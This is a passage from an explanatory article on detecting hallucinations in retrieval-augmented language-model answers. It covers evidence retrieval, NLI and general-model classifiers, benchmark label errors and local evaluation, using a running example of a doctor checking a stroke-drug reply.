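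Sources can also disagree. If one guideline recommends the stroke drug for everyone over 65 and another does not, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" will hide the disagreement. AVeriTeC has a separate label for claims with conflicting or selectively chosen evidence, but none of the four systems that Usmanova and colleagues tested with retrieved evidence scored above 0.18 F1 on it.

### Supported claims that are untrue

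A new search will not always expose a misprint in a trial report, because news stories based on the report would probably repeat it. A detector that found five such stories might count them as five independent confirmations, although they all relied on the same report.

Professional fact-checkers try to go back to the original source, and Eldifrawi and colleagues designed their system to do the same. But an original source may not be independent of the person making the claim. One of their examples is Donald Trump's 2025 claim that the Biden administration had spent millions on making mice transgender. News outlets called it false, but the system's preferred sources included spending records on the White House website that seemed to support it. Trump's own administration ran the website by then, so the records were weak evidence for his claim.

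Evidence can also be accurate but leave out something important. In another example, two people discuss *Dancing the Dream*, a book of poems by Michael Jackson, as if it were one of his songs. The benchmark's evidence included only the fact that Jackson wrote it, and the label was "factual".

A detector could similarly pass the guideline claim wrongly if it retrieved an outdated edition. Suppose an earlier edition recommended the drug for everyone over 65, and the current one says only that it "may be considered" for patients with atrial fibrillation. A detector that found the earlier edition would correctly report that the document supports the claim, but a doctor who relied on that verdict would be following withdrawn advice.

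### When the search finds nothing

If the detector has only the trial report, which does not mention guidelines, it should conclude that the evidence does not cover the guideline claim, even if every guideline recommends the drug.

A failed search counts more strongly against a claim when the search usually finds support for true claims. Suppose that 160 claims are true and 40 are false, and that the search finds support for 70% of the true claims and, because of misleading pages, 5% of the false ones. It would find no support for 48 true claims and 38 false ones. A detector that labelled all 86 of these claims false would be wrong about more than half of them.

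Experiments also show that evidence often exists for claims labelled as lacking it. Kolli and colleagues took 150 FEVER claims labelled NotEnoughInfo for which their system had found evidence. For over 70% of them, at least one of two human annotators judged the evidence sufficient. The annotators often disagreed about what was sufficient. The figure also does not apply to all NotEnoughInfo claims, because the sample contained only those for which the system had found evidence.

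CHECK puts coverage gaps in a separate category. A second classifier then estimates whether an answer in a gap is hallucinated, using how several language models predict the answer's words. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues reviewed the ten such answers it rated most suspect and the ten it rated least suspect, and found one mistake. Many of the least suspect answers were true and supported by the database, but the model acting as judge had missed the support because the wording was different. Some gaps therefore occur because the detector fails to recognise evidence it already has.

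### Claims less than a day old

Very recent claims are especially hard to check because little may have been written about them and early reports may change. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system that searches the web for news about a claim, has language models judge the articles, and combines the results. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant articles improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

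Seven professional fact-checkers checked 174 claims over six days, each claim less than 24 hours old. They judged the claims on the evidence available at the time, so a later correction would not count against them or RealTiCheck, the system being tested. RealTiCheck's results depended on how much of the evidence had to support a claim before it passed. With a threshold of 25%, F1 for supported claims was 0.83. Raising the threshold to 75% gave a precision of 0.88, meaning that the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, F1 reached 0.87.

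This test is more realistic than most because the claims were too new for the models to have learned the answers in training. The results are encouraging, but the scores treat "supported" as the positive class, so they do not directly measure how many unsupported claims the system caught.

### The case against retrieval

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a claim from its text alone, without searching for evidence. The researchers argue that retrieval is slow, that bad passages lead to bad verdicts, and that current methods make too little use of the knowledge already stored in the model.

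Their method, INTRA, uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads the claim. A simple classifier at each of the model's middle layers turns these numbers into a probability that the claim is true, and a weighted sum of the probabilities gives the final score. The researchers compared INTRA with a detector that gave the same model five search snippets. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would score 50.

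| Dataset | Type of claim | INTRA | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about well-known and obscure subjects | 89.3 | 72.8 |
| AVeriTeC | Real-world claims | 66.7 | 74.4 |
| X-Fact | Real-world claims in 25 languages | 57.1 | 73.3 |
| UHead | Long answers on popular subjects | 66.4 | 72.7 |
| WildHallucinations | Long answers on obscure subjects | 73.5 | 71.0 |
| Cities | City and country pairs | 99.0 | 98.4 |
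| Common Claims | Short model-written statements | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| Companies | Facts about companies | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| CounterFact | Simple facts and altered versions | 79.1 | 74.3 |
| Average | | 77.7 | 77.7 |

INTRA and the search method have the same average score, and in a speed test INTRA took about 0.06 seconds per claim, while search took 0.95. But INTRA had its largest lead on PopQA, and it was trained on other questions from that dataset. Without PopQA, search averages 78.3 and INTRA 76.2. Search also did much better on AVeriTeC and X-Fact, the two sets of claims that people had made in public. Averaged over three models and all nine datasets, search scored 77.5 and INTRA 73.3.

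The case for skipping search is stronger with larger models. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 from memory, but they did not test it with search. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison on FaStFact-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 without search scored 72.2 macro-F1. It beat every search-based system except EAVer, but accepted 42% of the unsupported claims.

These results support the complaint that poor retrieval limits detectors, but they don't show that detectors can work without documents. A model's training data cannot include a guideline revised after training or a hospital's private records, and a score produced without retrieval gives the doctor no passage to read. Searching only when the model's confidence is low, as FIRE and EAVer do, is a reasonable compromise if that confidence is reliable. However, Xie and colleagues found that models were sometimes confident and wrong,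 and in those cases the detector would skip the search that could have corrected them.

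## Classifying each claim against its evidence

The classifier compares the claim with the retrieved passages and returns a label or a score. It may be a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI), a small model trained to find hallucinations, or a general language model following written instructions. Two of the claims about the stroke drug are hard for all three. One uses the figure 30%, but the trial report contains the stroke rates 10% and 7% and not that figure. The other uses the word "recommend", but the guideline's wording is "may be considered".

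### Turning a claim and a passage into probabilities

An NLI classifier takes a passage and a claim as input and produces three raw scores, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw scores are z_E, z_N and z_C, then

P(entailment) = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C)),

and the other two probabilities have the same form. Suppose the passage gives the trial's enrolment as 412, and the raw scores for the enrolment claim are 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

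Most detectors keep only the entailment probability and pass the claim if it exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the passage contradicts the claim or is irrelevant to it, so a true claim checked against the wrong page can score as low as a false one. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, tested two claims against the passage "I am a dog". "I am a cat", which the passage contradicts, scored 0.023, and "You are a cat", which the passage has no bearing on, scored 0.022.

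Using the contradiction probability alongside the entailment probability does little to improve the binary verdict. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) tried this in *SummaC* with three NLI models, and balanced accuracy changed by between -0.4 and +1.0 percentage points. The contradiction probability is more useful when the detector reports contradicted claims separately.

### Cutting up long documents

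The early NLI datasets mostly paired single sentences, and models trained on them can fail on whole documents. Laban and colleagues give the example of a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the article. When an NLI model received both texts whole, it gave a 0.91 probability that the article entailed the summary. The researchers then had the model score each article sentence against each summary sentence, and kept the best score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which made the unsupported sentence easy to identify. Their average, 0.67, became the score for the whole summary.

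How much it helps to split texts into sentences depends on the model's training data. For a model trained on MNLI, a broad NLI dataset, comparing sentences instead of whole texts raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. For a model trained on both MNLI and a newer dataset, VitaminC, balanced accuracy was 72.1% either way.

Keeping only the best score also makes the result depend on a single number, which may be a fluke. A second version of SummaC instead applies a small trained layer to the distribution of all the scores for a summary sentence. This raised average balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4% but made the result harder to trace to a particular sentence in the article.

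Newer classifiers can take longer passages, but many still split a document into pieces, check the claim against each one, and use the highest score. FactCG (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with pieces of about 400 or 550 tokens (words or parts of words), split between sentences.

This rule prevents irrelevant passages from lowering the score of a claim that one passage fully supports. However, each extra passage adds another chance of a mistakenly high score. If the classifier wrongly accepted a false claim on 2% of irrelevant passages, and these mistakes were independent, a false claim checked against 20 such passages would have a 33% chance of being accepted.

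### From claim scores to an answer score

Some detectors also combine the claim scores into one score for the answer. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, gives formulas for a method that retrieves five passages for each claim. The evidence score of claim c is

Ev(c) = the largest value, over the passages e, of P(entailment | e, c) × rel(e, c),

where rel(e, c) is the relevance score that the search gave the passage. For an answer with N claims, the hallucination score is

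s = 1 − (Ev(c₁) + … + Ev(c_N)) / N.

The stroke reply might produce these invented scores:

| Claim | Best passage | P(entailment) | Relevance | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 patients | Trial report | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| The drug cut strokes by 30% | Trial report | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Guidelines recommend it for everyone over 65 | Guideline | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

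A news story about the trial might also support the enrolment claim, with an entailment probability of 0.90 and a relevance of 0.60. These multiply to only 0.54, so the formula does not use the story. The three evidence scores average 0.47, so the reply's hallucination score is 0.53.

Averaging can hide a single bad claim in a long answer. If 17 claims have evidence scores of 0.95 and one has a score of 0.05, the hallucination score is only 0.10. The doctor would need to see the individual scores, or at least the lowest one.

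The method did badly in Cherif's own test on 600 answers from four small language models. It gave right and wrong answers almost the same scores, with the right ones scoring slightly higher for hallucination. Cherif attributes this to the small size of the models that wrote the answers, and reversed the scores before comparing methods. A user would need a set of answers already marked right or wrong to know that the scores should be reversed.

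### When the support is spread out

Taking the best passage score fails when no single passage contains all the support. Yang and Huang demonstrate this with the claim "Capital of CountryA is CityA":

| Passage given to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.030 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.117 |
| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

A detector that scored the sentences separately would use a score of 0.117 and reject the claim. With both sentences in one passage, the claim would pass a threshold of 0.5. Even together, the two sentences don't strictly prove the claim, because a city can be the capital of a region rather than a country. Munich, for example, is a capital city and is in Germany, but it is the capital of Bavaria. A score of 0.632 may therefore be about right.

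The stroke reply has the same problem if the detector checks the word "so", which implies that guidelines recommend the drug because of the trial. The trial report can show what the trial found, and the guideline can show what it recommends and which studies it cites. If the guideline cites the trial only by a reference number, the classifier may also need the reference list, which could be in another piece of the document.

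Putting all the retrieved text into one passage would solve this, but small NLI models can't handle that much text. Yang and Huang instead group related pieces before scoring them. Their system links pieces of text with similar meanings and merges them into groups of up to 1,024 tokens. The classifier scores each group k, and the final score is

S = r₁e₁ + … + r_K e_K,

where e_k is the entailment score of group k and r_k is its share of the total relevance. In one case, the claim was that the manager of the football club Tianjin Quanjian had previously been a captain. No passage identified Fabio Cannavaro as both manager and former captain, and the best single score was 0.115. After the system merged the two relevant passages, the score was 0.842.

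The researchers tested the system on 72,391 examples made from questions that require facts from two documents. On the hardest of these, HHEM, a very small NLI model, improved from 52.5% accuracy, close to guessing, to 82.4%. MiniCheck, a larger classifier, improved from 78.3% to 85.0%. TrueTeacher, which has 11 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% to 80.2%, so grouping seems to matter less for models that can already handle longer text.

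These questions suit the method unusually well because each one needs two documents. On RAGTruth answers written from data tables, the version with HHEM had an F1 of 41.0%, while flagging every answer would have scored 78.3%. Grouping also relies on similarity of meaning, not logic, so it may fail to group two passages that matter only in combination.

### What the training data taught the classifiers

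Another approach is to train the classifier on examples where it has to combine facts, which the first NLI collections had few of. Zha and colleagues used much more varied data to train AlignScore, which they introduced in 2023. They converted several language tasks to the same format, which gave them 4.7 million training examples for a model with 355 million parameters.

MiniCheck's developers used far fewer examples, but designed them to produce a classifier that checks every fact in a claim and can combine information from several sentences. *MiniCheck* illustrates the difficulty with a discussion of airline delays. One speaker reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems, and another accepts the excuse about weather but not the one about labour. A summary claims that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The summary is wrong about the weather, but a classifier can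 detect this only by separating the two excuses and checking each against the second speaker's reply.

In one of their two methods for generating training examples, the developers used GPT-3.5 to split a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 then wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. If the claim was that drug X cut strokes by 30%, one sentence might say that 10% of patients without the drug had strokes, and the other that 7% of those taking it did. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing both sentences, which supports the claim, and a very similar one missing one of the sentences, which doesn't. The classifier can't get both right by matching topics.

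The second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised parts of each document, and the developers removed the document's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the summary were no longer supported. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of NLI examples that people had written to fool existing models.

The type of training data mattered. A Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters reached 61.4% average balanced accuracy after training on all of ANLI, and 74.7% after training on the MiniCheck data. GPT-4 reached 75.3%, but running it on the 13,000 test claims cost $107, compared with $0.24 for the small model. The developers also trained AlignScore further on only their 14,000 examples, which improved it from 70.4% to 72.7%.

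Lei and colleagues then found that MiniCheck's examples were still simpler than real model output. They used GPT-4o to extract the relationships in documents and counted how many connected relationships each supported claim relied on. For example, "Drug X was tested in the trial" and "the trial enrolled 412 patients" would count as two relationships. Only 6% of the MiniCheck claims made from real documents relied on three or more, compared with 16% to 25% of claims in RAGTruth, depending on the task.

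FactCG's training data includes claims that GPT-4o wrote from chains of three or four relationships in a document, with each claim using the whole chain. To create unsupported examples, GPT-4o then removed one of the relationships from the document. The training data also includes claims adapted from existing questions that need several facts to answer. No language model has to judge whether a claim is supported, so the labels aren't affected by errors in such judgments. The labels can still be wrong if GPT-4o removes a relationship from one sentence but leaves another sentence that implies it.

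ClearCheck, introduced in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), can also reason in words before it answers. The researchers had found that MiniCheck did much worse than the best general model on claims that needed complex reasoning. They trained ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on ANLI, new synthetic examples and written reasoning from a Llama model about 50 times larger. This training improved results on the harder claims without lowering them on the others.

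### Asking a general model to judge

A detector can also give a general language model the claim, the passages and instructions for deciding whether the passages support the claim. This needs no training, and the same model can handle tables, several documents or an unusual definition of support. The instructions may include worked examples, which improved the results of 11 of the 12 models that Seo and colleagues tested. Examples can cover cases that general instructions leave unclear. For instance, an example in which a fall from 50 to 40 supports the claim of a 20% cut gives the model a similar case to follow when it checks the stroke figures.

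The quality of the verdict depends heavily on the model. Without extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 56.3 macro-F1 in the comparison by Si and colleagues, and the 405-billion-parameter version scored 75.8. Letting a model reason first also helps. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8 when it answered directly and 84.4 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

General models used to cost much more than trained classifiers, but this now depends on the model. For about 1,200 claims, Si and colleagues paid $140.60 to use OpenAI's o1, $15.30 for GPT-5.2 and $1.20 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. Their own small classifier, FaithLens, cost $0.10. The difference in cost is still large for a service checking millions of claims a day, but small for a hospital checking a few hundred.

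### Checking names and numbers separately

Some hallucinations change only one name or number in an otherwise sound sentence. A classifier that scores the whole sentence may miss the change because everything else matches the evidence. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, EAEV, that checks each name, number and noun phrase in an answer separately.

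For each one, the method finds the most relevant piece of the retrieved text and compares them in three ways:

- Identity measures whether the same words appear in both, allowing for small differences in spelling or word order.
- Meaning measures their similarity in the same way as a meaning-based search.
- Consistency compares the numbers they contain. If N(s) is the set of numbers in the answer's phrase and N(e) the set in the evidence, the score is |N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|, the share of all the numbers that appear in both.

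The method measures support for the phrase as a weighted sum of these scores, giving consistency more weight when the phrase is a number. It deducts points if simple rules detect a contradiction, such as conflicting dates.

It then tests whether the support is stable by recalculating the score after removing the best piece of evidence, and again after changing punctuation, spacing and symbols. It keeps the lowest score, so a match that depends on formatting should score poorly. But removing the best evidence also penalises facts that appear only once, as the enrolment figure might in a trial report.

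The stroke reply shows other weaknesses. If the evidence contains 10% and 7%, the consistency score for "30%" is 0, even though 30% follows from them. If the evidence also includes the enrolment figure, the score for "412" is only 1/3, because two of the three numbers in the evidence are not in the phrase. The guideline claim might score well because "drug X" and "65" both appear in the guideline. Its error is mostly in the verb "recommend", which EAEV misses because it doesn't check verbs.

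Jia and colleagues use these scores to create training examples rather than directly as verdicts. Tags in the examples mark the unsupported names and numbers, and a language model is trained to add such tags itself. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way had an average ROC-AUC of 87.6 on three datasets, compared with 84.2 for the best other method. The trained model may have learned to avoid some of the weaknesses above. But the researchers scored whole answers, so the results do not show how often the tags were on the right words.

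### How the classifiers compare

Si and colleagues ran the main trained classifiers and several general models on the same 12 tasks in December 2025. Eleven of the tasks come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the MiniCheck team assembled from existing datasets. The twelfth, HoVer, contains claims that require several facts to verify. Si and colleagues used a version of the data in which Seo and colleagues had removed ambiguous claims and corrected wrong labels.

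| Classifier | Parameters | Training examples | Average macro-F1 | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | not published | general model | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 | 82.9 |

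FaithLens, which also writes explanations, did about as well as GPT-5.2. Their scores differed by 0.3 points, which is too little to rank them on a test of about 1,200 claims. A small model trained for this task can therefore match a much larger general one on this kind of text.

The HoVer results partly support the ideas behind the training data. ClearCheck scored 5.4 points higher on HoVer than MiniCheck, though their averages were nearly equal, which suggests that its harder examples and written reasoning helped. FactCG's longer chains brought no such advantage, as it scored slightly below AlignScore on HoVer despite a better average. Its training may have improved its checking in general, or taught it to spot the gaps that deleting a relationship leaves in a document.

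These figures are not comparable with those on the public LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, which uses balanced accuracy. Bergeron and colleagues report that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model scores 77.4% on that leaderboard and GPT-4o scores 75.9%. FaithLens's 86.4 is 9 points above MiniCheck's leaderboard score, but its lead over MiniCheck on the same test was 5.7 points.

One reason is that macro-F1 depends on the share of claims that are hallucinated, while balanced accuracy does not. If its error rates stayed the same, the detector in the earlier example of 200 claims would keep its balanced accuracy of 82.5%. But its macro-F1 would fall from about 81% when one claim in five is hallucinated to 75% when one in ten is, because a larger share of its warnings would be false alarms.

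The leaderboard also uses different data from Si and colleagues' test. It keeps the original labels and the ambiguous claims, and it leaves out HoVer. On ExpertQA, which both include, MiniCheck has a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on the leaderboard and a macro-F1 of 72.9 in Si and colleagues' test. It isn't possible to tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the measure and how much from the data.

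Newer general models have replaced GPT-5.2 since Si and colleagues tested it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, misjudged about a fifth of the claims in a small test by Usmanova and colleagues, even with evidence chosen by annotators. That test used different datasets and measured plain accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.8 would beat GPT-5.2 or FaithLens on Si and colleagues' test.

### Errors that recur

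An average score does not show which kinds of claims a classifier gets wrong. The clearest measurements are for claims that need several reasoning steps. On HoVer, a dataset of such claims, MiniCheck scored almost 6 points below its average, and GPT-5.2 about 3 points below. In Yang and Huang's two-document test, GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.0% when the false answer named the wrong person or thing, and 79.8% when it combined correct facts wrongly. Wrong combinations are hard to spot because every part of the claim appears somewhere in the evidence.

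Arithmetic adds another step. To confirm the 30%, a classifier has to recognise 10% and 7% as the two groups' stroke rates and then work out the relative reduction. A small NLI model that outputs a score directly can't write out this calculation, and may reject the claim because "30" is not in the passage. A model that writes out its reasoning is more likely to classify the claim correctly.

A classifier might also make the opposite mistake. If the reply had given the cut as 3%, the classifier might pass it because 10 minus 7 is 3. But the fall is 3 percentage points, and most readers would take "cut strokes by 3%" to mean a much smaller effect. Rounding can also make the right label unclear. Seo and colleagues mention a document with the figure 1000.3 and a claim with 1000, where the label depends on how exact the number needs to be.

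Dates need more context than other numbers. Suppose the trial report gives 2019 as the year enrolment ended and 2021 as the year the results appeared. A claim that the results appeared in 2019 is false even though 2019 is in the passage, so the classifier has to match each year to the right event. Other passages use relative dates. If a news story describes the trial as having ended "last year", it supports the claim that the trial ended in 2024 only if it was published in 2025. The detector therefore has to give the classifier the publication date along with the text.

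A classifier can also err when the evidence is about the right subject but is hedged, making it weaker than the claim. For example, "may be considered" in the evidence leaves the decision to the doctor, while "recommend" in the claim advises giving the drug. The two sentences share most of their important words, so a classifier that relies on similarity could easily mark the claim as supported.

The synthetic training data may not help much with this, because MiniCheck and FactCG mostly create unsupported examples by deleting something from a document. That teaches a classifier to notice missing information, but the guideline contains the information in a weaker form. Examples that changed "recommend" to "may be considered", or "causes" to "is linked to", would target the problem more directly.

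Negation can change the meaning of a sentence while leaving nearly all its words in place. "The drug reduced bleeding" and "The drug did not reduce bleeding" name the same drug and outcome, so comparing names and numbers would miss the difference. NLI training should help here, since it includes many contradictions. Negation is harder to detect when it is in another sentence, as when a report describes an expected benefit and then adds that the trial did not find it. If the detector splits the document between those two sentences and keeps only the highest support score, the first sentence could make the claim look supported, and the sentence that refutes it would not affect the verdict.

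## Measuring the detector's errors and setting a threshold

A published score measures how well a detector did on one set of claims with one set of labels. A hospital that wants to use the detector needs to know whether those labels were right and how well the detector would do on answers from the hospital's own assistant. The hospital also has to decide how doubtful a claim must be before the detector flags it.

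### What LLM-AggreFact contains

*MiniCheck* introduced the LLM-AggreFact benchmark in 2024 with ten datasets, and RAGTruth has since become the eleventh. Each item has a document, a claim and a human annotator's label. Most claims are sentences that language models wrote when summarizing news, interviews and meetings or answering questions. One dataset uses claims that people wrote for Wikipedia. The models' mistakes are real, because nobody planted errors in any of the claims.

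The benchmark has no separate label for contradicted claims because contradictions were rare in the data. The developers also assumed that a single document would contain all the support for a claim, so the benchmark hardly tests claims that need more than one. An example is the inference marked by "so" in the stroke reply, which needs both the trial report and the guideline.

Earlier studies often chose a separate threshold for each dataset. The MiniCheck paper instead used the midpoint of each classifier's range, usually 0.5, for every dataset, because a new user would have no labelled data for tuning. Most classifiers gave scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold made little difference.

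The average score hides large differences between datasets. GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 87.8% on Reveal but 59.2% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to expert-written questions. None of the 18 classifiers in the comparison scored above 60% on ExpertQA. When every system does little better than guessing, the claims may be very hard to classify, or the labels may be wrong.

### Ambiguous and incorrect labels

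Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. The benchmarks were the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact plus SciFact, HoVer and CoverBench, which includes claims about tables and other structured data. They first used a language model to remove statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" refers to. This step removed about 42% of the original examples.

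Four language models then judged each remaining example and gave their reasons. On 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Another model checked whether the reasoning in these cases was complete, logical and faithful to the document. This left 344 examples for people to inspect. Two of the researchers examined each one, taking about four minutes on average. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of them, then reviewed many of the disagreements to correct their mistakes.

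| Finding | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The right label was debatable | 159 | 9.1% |
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Seo and colleagues sorted the debatable examples by the main cause of the ambiguity:

- Context (37.7%): the document is incomplete or refers to something indirectly. For example, a claim may give someone's full name when the document has only part of it.
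- Language (29.6%): a word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning.
- Knowledge (20.1%): the verdict depends on a fact outside the document, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.
- Numbers (10.1%): the verdict depends on rounding or precision.

The remaining 2.5% did not fit any of these groups.

Many of the wrong labels marked supported claims as unsupported. After the review, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 in the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. Wrong labels therefore probably explain part of the low scores on ExpertQA.

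Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the wrong labels changed the order of the models. These are the top five of the nine in the comparison, with their macro-F1 scores:

| Model | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |
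| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |

The way the labels were corrected may partly explain MiniCheck's fall. The researchers inspected a label only if a language model disagreed with it, so every correction moved a label towards some model's verdict. They excluded the four models that had judged the examples from the ranking. But o1 comes from the same company as two of those models, and R1-Llama is closely related to a third, so o1 and R1-Llama may tend to give similar verdicts to them.

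On the ambiguous examples alone, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. Both scores are far below random guessing, mainly because an example could enter this group only if a strong model had given an answer that differed from its label. The scores therefore don't show that the smaller model is better at hard cases. The agreement between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more informative. They gave the same answer on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

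About 16% of the examples had a wrong or debatable label. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered the examples, balanced the labels and inspected only a fifth of what remained. Still, a lead of two or three points on such a benchmark may come from the labels rather than from a better detector.

A general model's prompt can affect its score as much as the labels do. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt, three for each relation between claim and document, raised macro-F1 on the cleaned data from 83.3 to 87.3 for GPT-4o and from 85.4 to 88.7 for o1, the best result in the study. Four other sets of nine examples gave GPT-4o scores between 86.4 and 87.4, so the choice of examples made little difference. A comparison that tests general models without examples is therefore likely to underrate them.

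### RAGTruth and the errors its annotators missed

LLM-AggreFact's annotators saw one claim at a time, but RAGTruth's had to find the errors in whole answers. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave each of six language models 2,965 tasks and collected 17,790 answers. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and wrote descriptions of restaurants and bars from structured records and customer reviews.

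Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or related subjects marked the hallucinated words in each answer, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and on 78.8% of the marked passages. In one example, the source recommends having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy but adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as a conflict.

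They also labelled each error as a conflict or an addition, and as evident or subtle. Additional tags mark cases that some users might want to treat differently. One marks statements that are missing from the source but may be true. Another marks answers that treat a blank field as "no", for example by stating that a restaurant has no Wi-Fi when its Wi-Fi field is empty.

Under these labels, 43.1% of the answers contained a hallucination. The rate was 68.6% for the business descriptions and about 30% for the other two tasks. All six models are now obsolete, so the rates are useful mainly for interpreting detectors' scores on this dataset.

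Later reviews found that the original annotators had missed many hallucinations. RAGTruth++ re-annotated 408 of the answers and increased the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then reviewed 2,675 answers to create RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model's judgements differed from the original labels on 1,546 answers, which two of the researchers checked. They found at least one hallucination in 676 answers in which the original annotators had marked none. RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original.

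Many of the missed errors are small. One source describes an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model's summary gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another summary, the model changed "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe". Statements more general than the source are the largest group, at 39% of the newly marked passages. Another 18% present an inference as an established fact, much as the stroke reply turns "may be considered" into a recommendation.

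These omissions make detectors look worse than they are, because a correct flag counts as a false alarm if the annotators missed the error. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to find hallucinated answers, it caught 97.9% of those the annotators had labeled. Only 46.9% of its flags matched the labels, but some of the others were probably right.

The new labels also need some caution. One of the detectors Yu and colleagues tested on RAGTruth-Enhance was their own. They kept an answer's original label whenever the language model agreed with it. They checked only 70 of these answers and found the labels over 98% accurate, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of several percent. Results also differ widely between the two new versions. Vectara's commercial detector caught 26.9% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++ and 60.8% in RAGTruth-Enhance, which also includes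 the business descriptions.

### Testing a detector on local answers

A hospital can get a better estimate by testing the detector on a random sample of its own assistant's answers. If the hospital used only answers that doctors had complained about, the sample would contain too many hallucinations, and the detector's flags would look more reliable than they are in daily use.

Two people should label each claim independently, without seeing the detector's verdict. They need written rules for borderline cases, such as whether a document that reports a fall from 10% to 7% supports a claim of a 30% reduction, and whether a true statement that is missing from the documents counts as a hallucination.

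Even experts can label claims inconsistently. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in SciHal, a competition to detect hallucinations in answers about scientific papers. Subject experts had labelled the claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. When the reference lacked information, they sometimes chose "contradicted" and sometimes "unverifiable", with nearly identical justifications. The best system reached an F1 of only 0.60, averaged over the three labels in proportion to their frequency. The test was unusually hard because it consisted of claims on which an expert and a language model had at first disagreed.

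The two labellers can settle some disagreements by discussing them. They should mark the claims they still disagree on as disputed and calculate the detector's results with and without them. If the results differ a lot, the hospital needs clearer labelling rules before it can judge the detector.

RAGTruth shows that labels can be incomplete even when agreement between labellers is high. After labelling, the labellers can recheck the claims where the detector disagrees with them. They should also recheck a random sample of the claims where it agrees, or they will correct only the labelling mistakes that count against the detector.

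Measuring how many hallucinations a detector misses takes a lot of work. If 5% of claims are hallucinated, a sample of 1,000 claims contains only about 50 hallucinations, and a measured recall of 84% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. If two people each labelled every claim, at four minutes a claim, the sample would take about 133 hours of work in total. Labelling only the flagged claims is much quicker, but it measures only precision, not how many hallucinations the detector misses.

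Because one score for the whole detector doesn't show which part needs fixing, the hospital can test each stage separately. People supply the correct input for each stage, so mistakes from earlier stages don't affect the result.

| Stage | Input | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The assistant's answer | Claims that the splitter left out, added or changed |
| Retrieval | Claims written by people | Claims for which the search found the passages needed to judge them |
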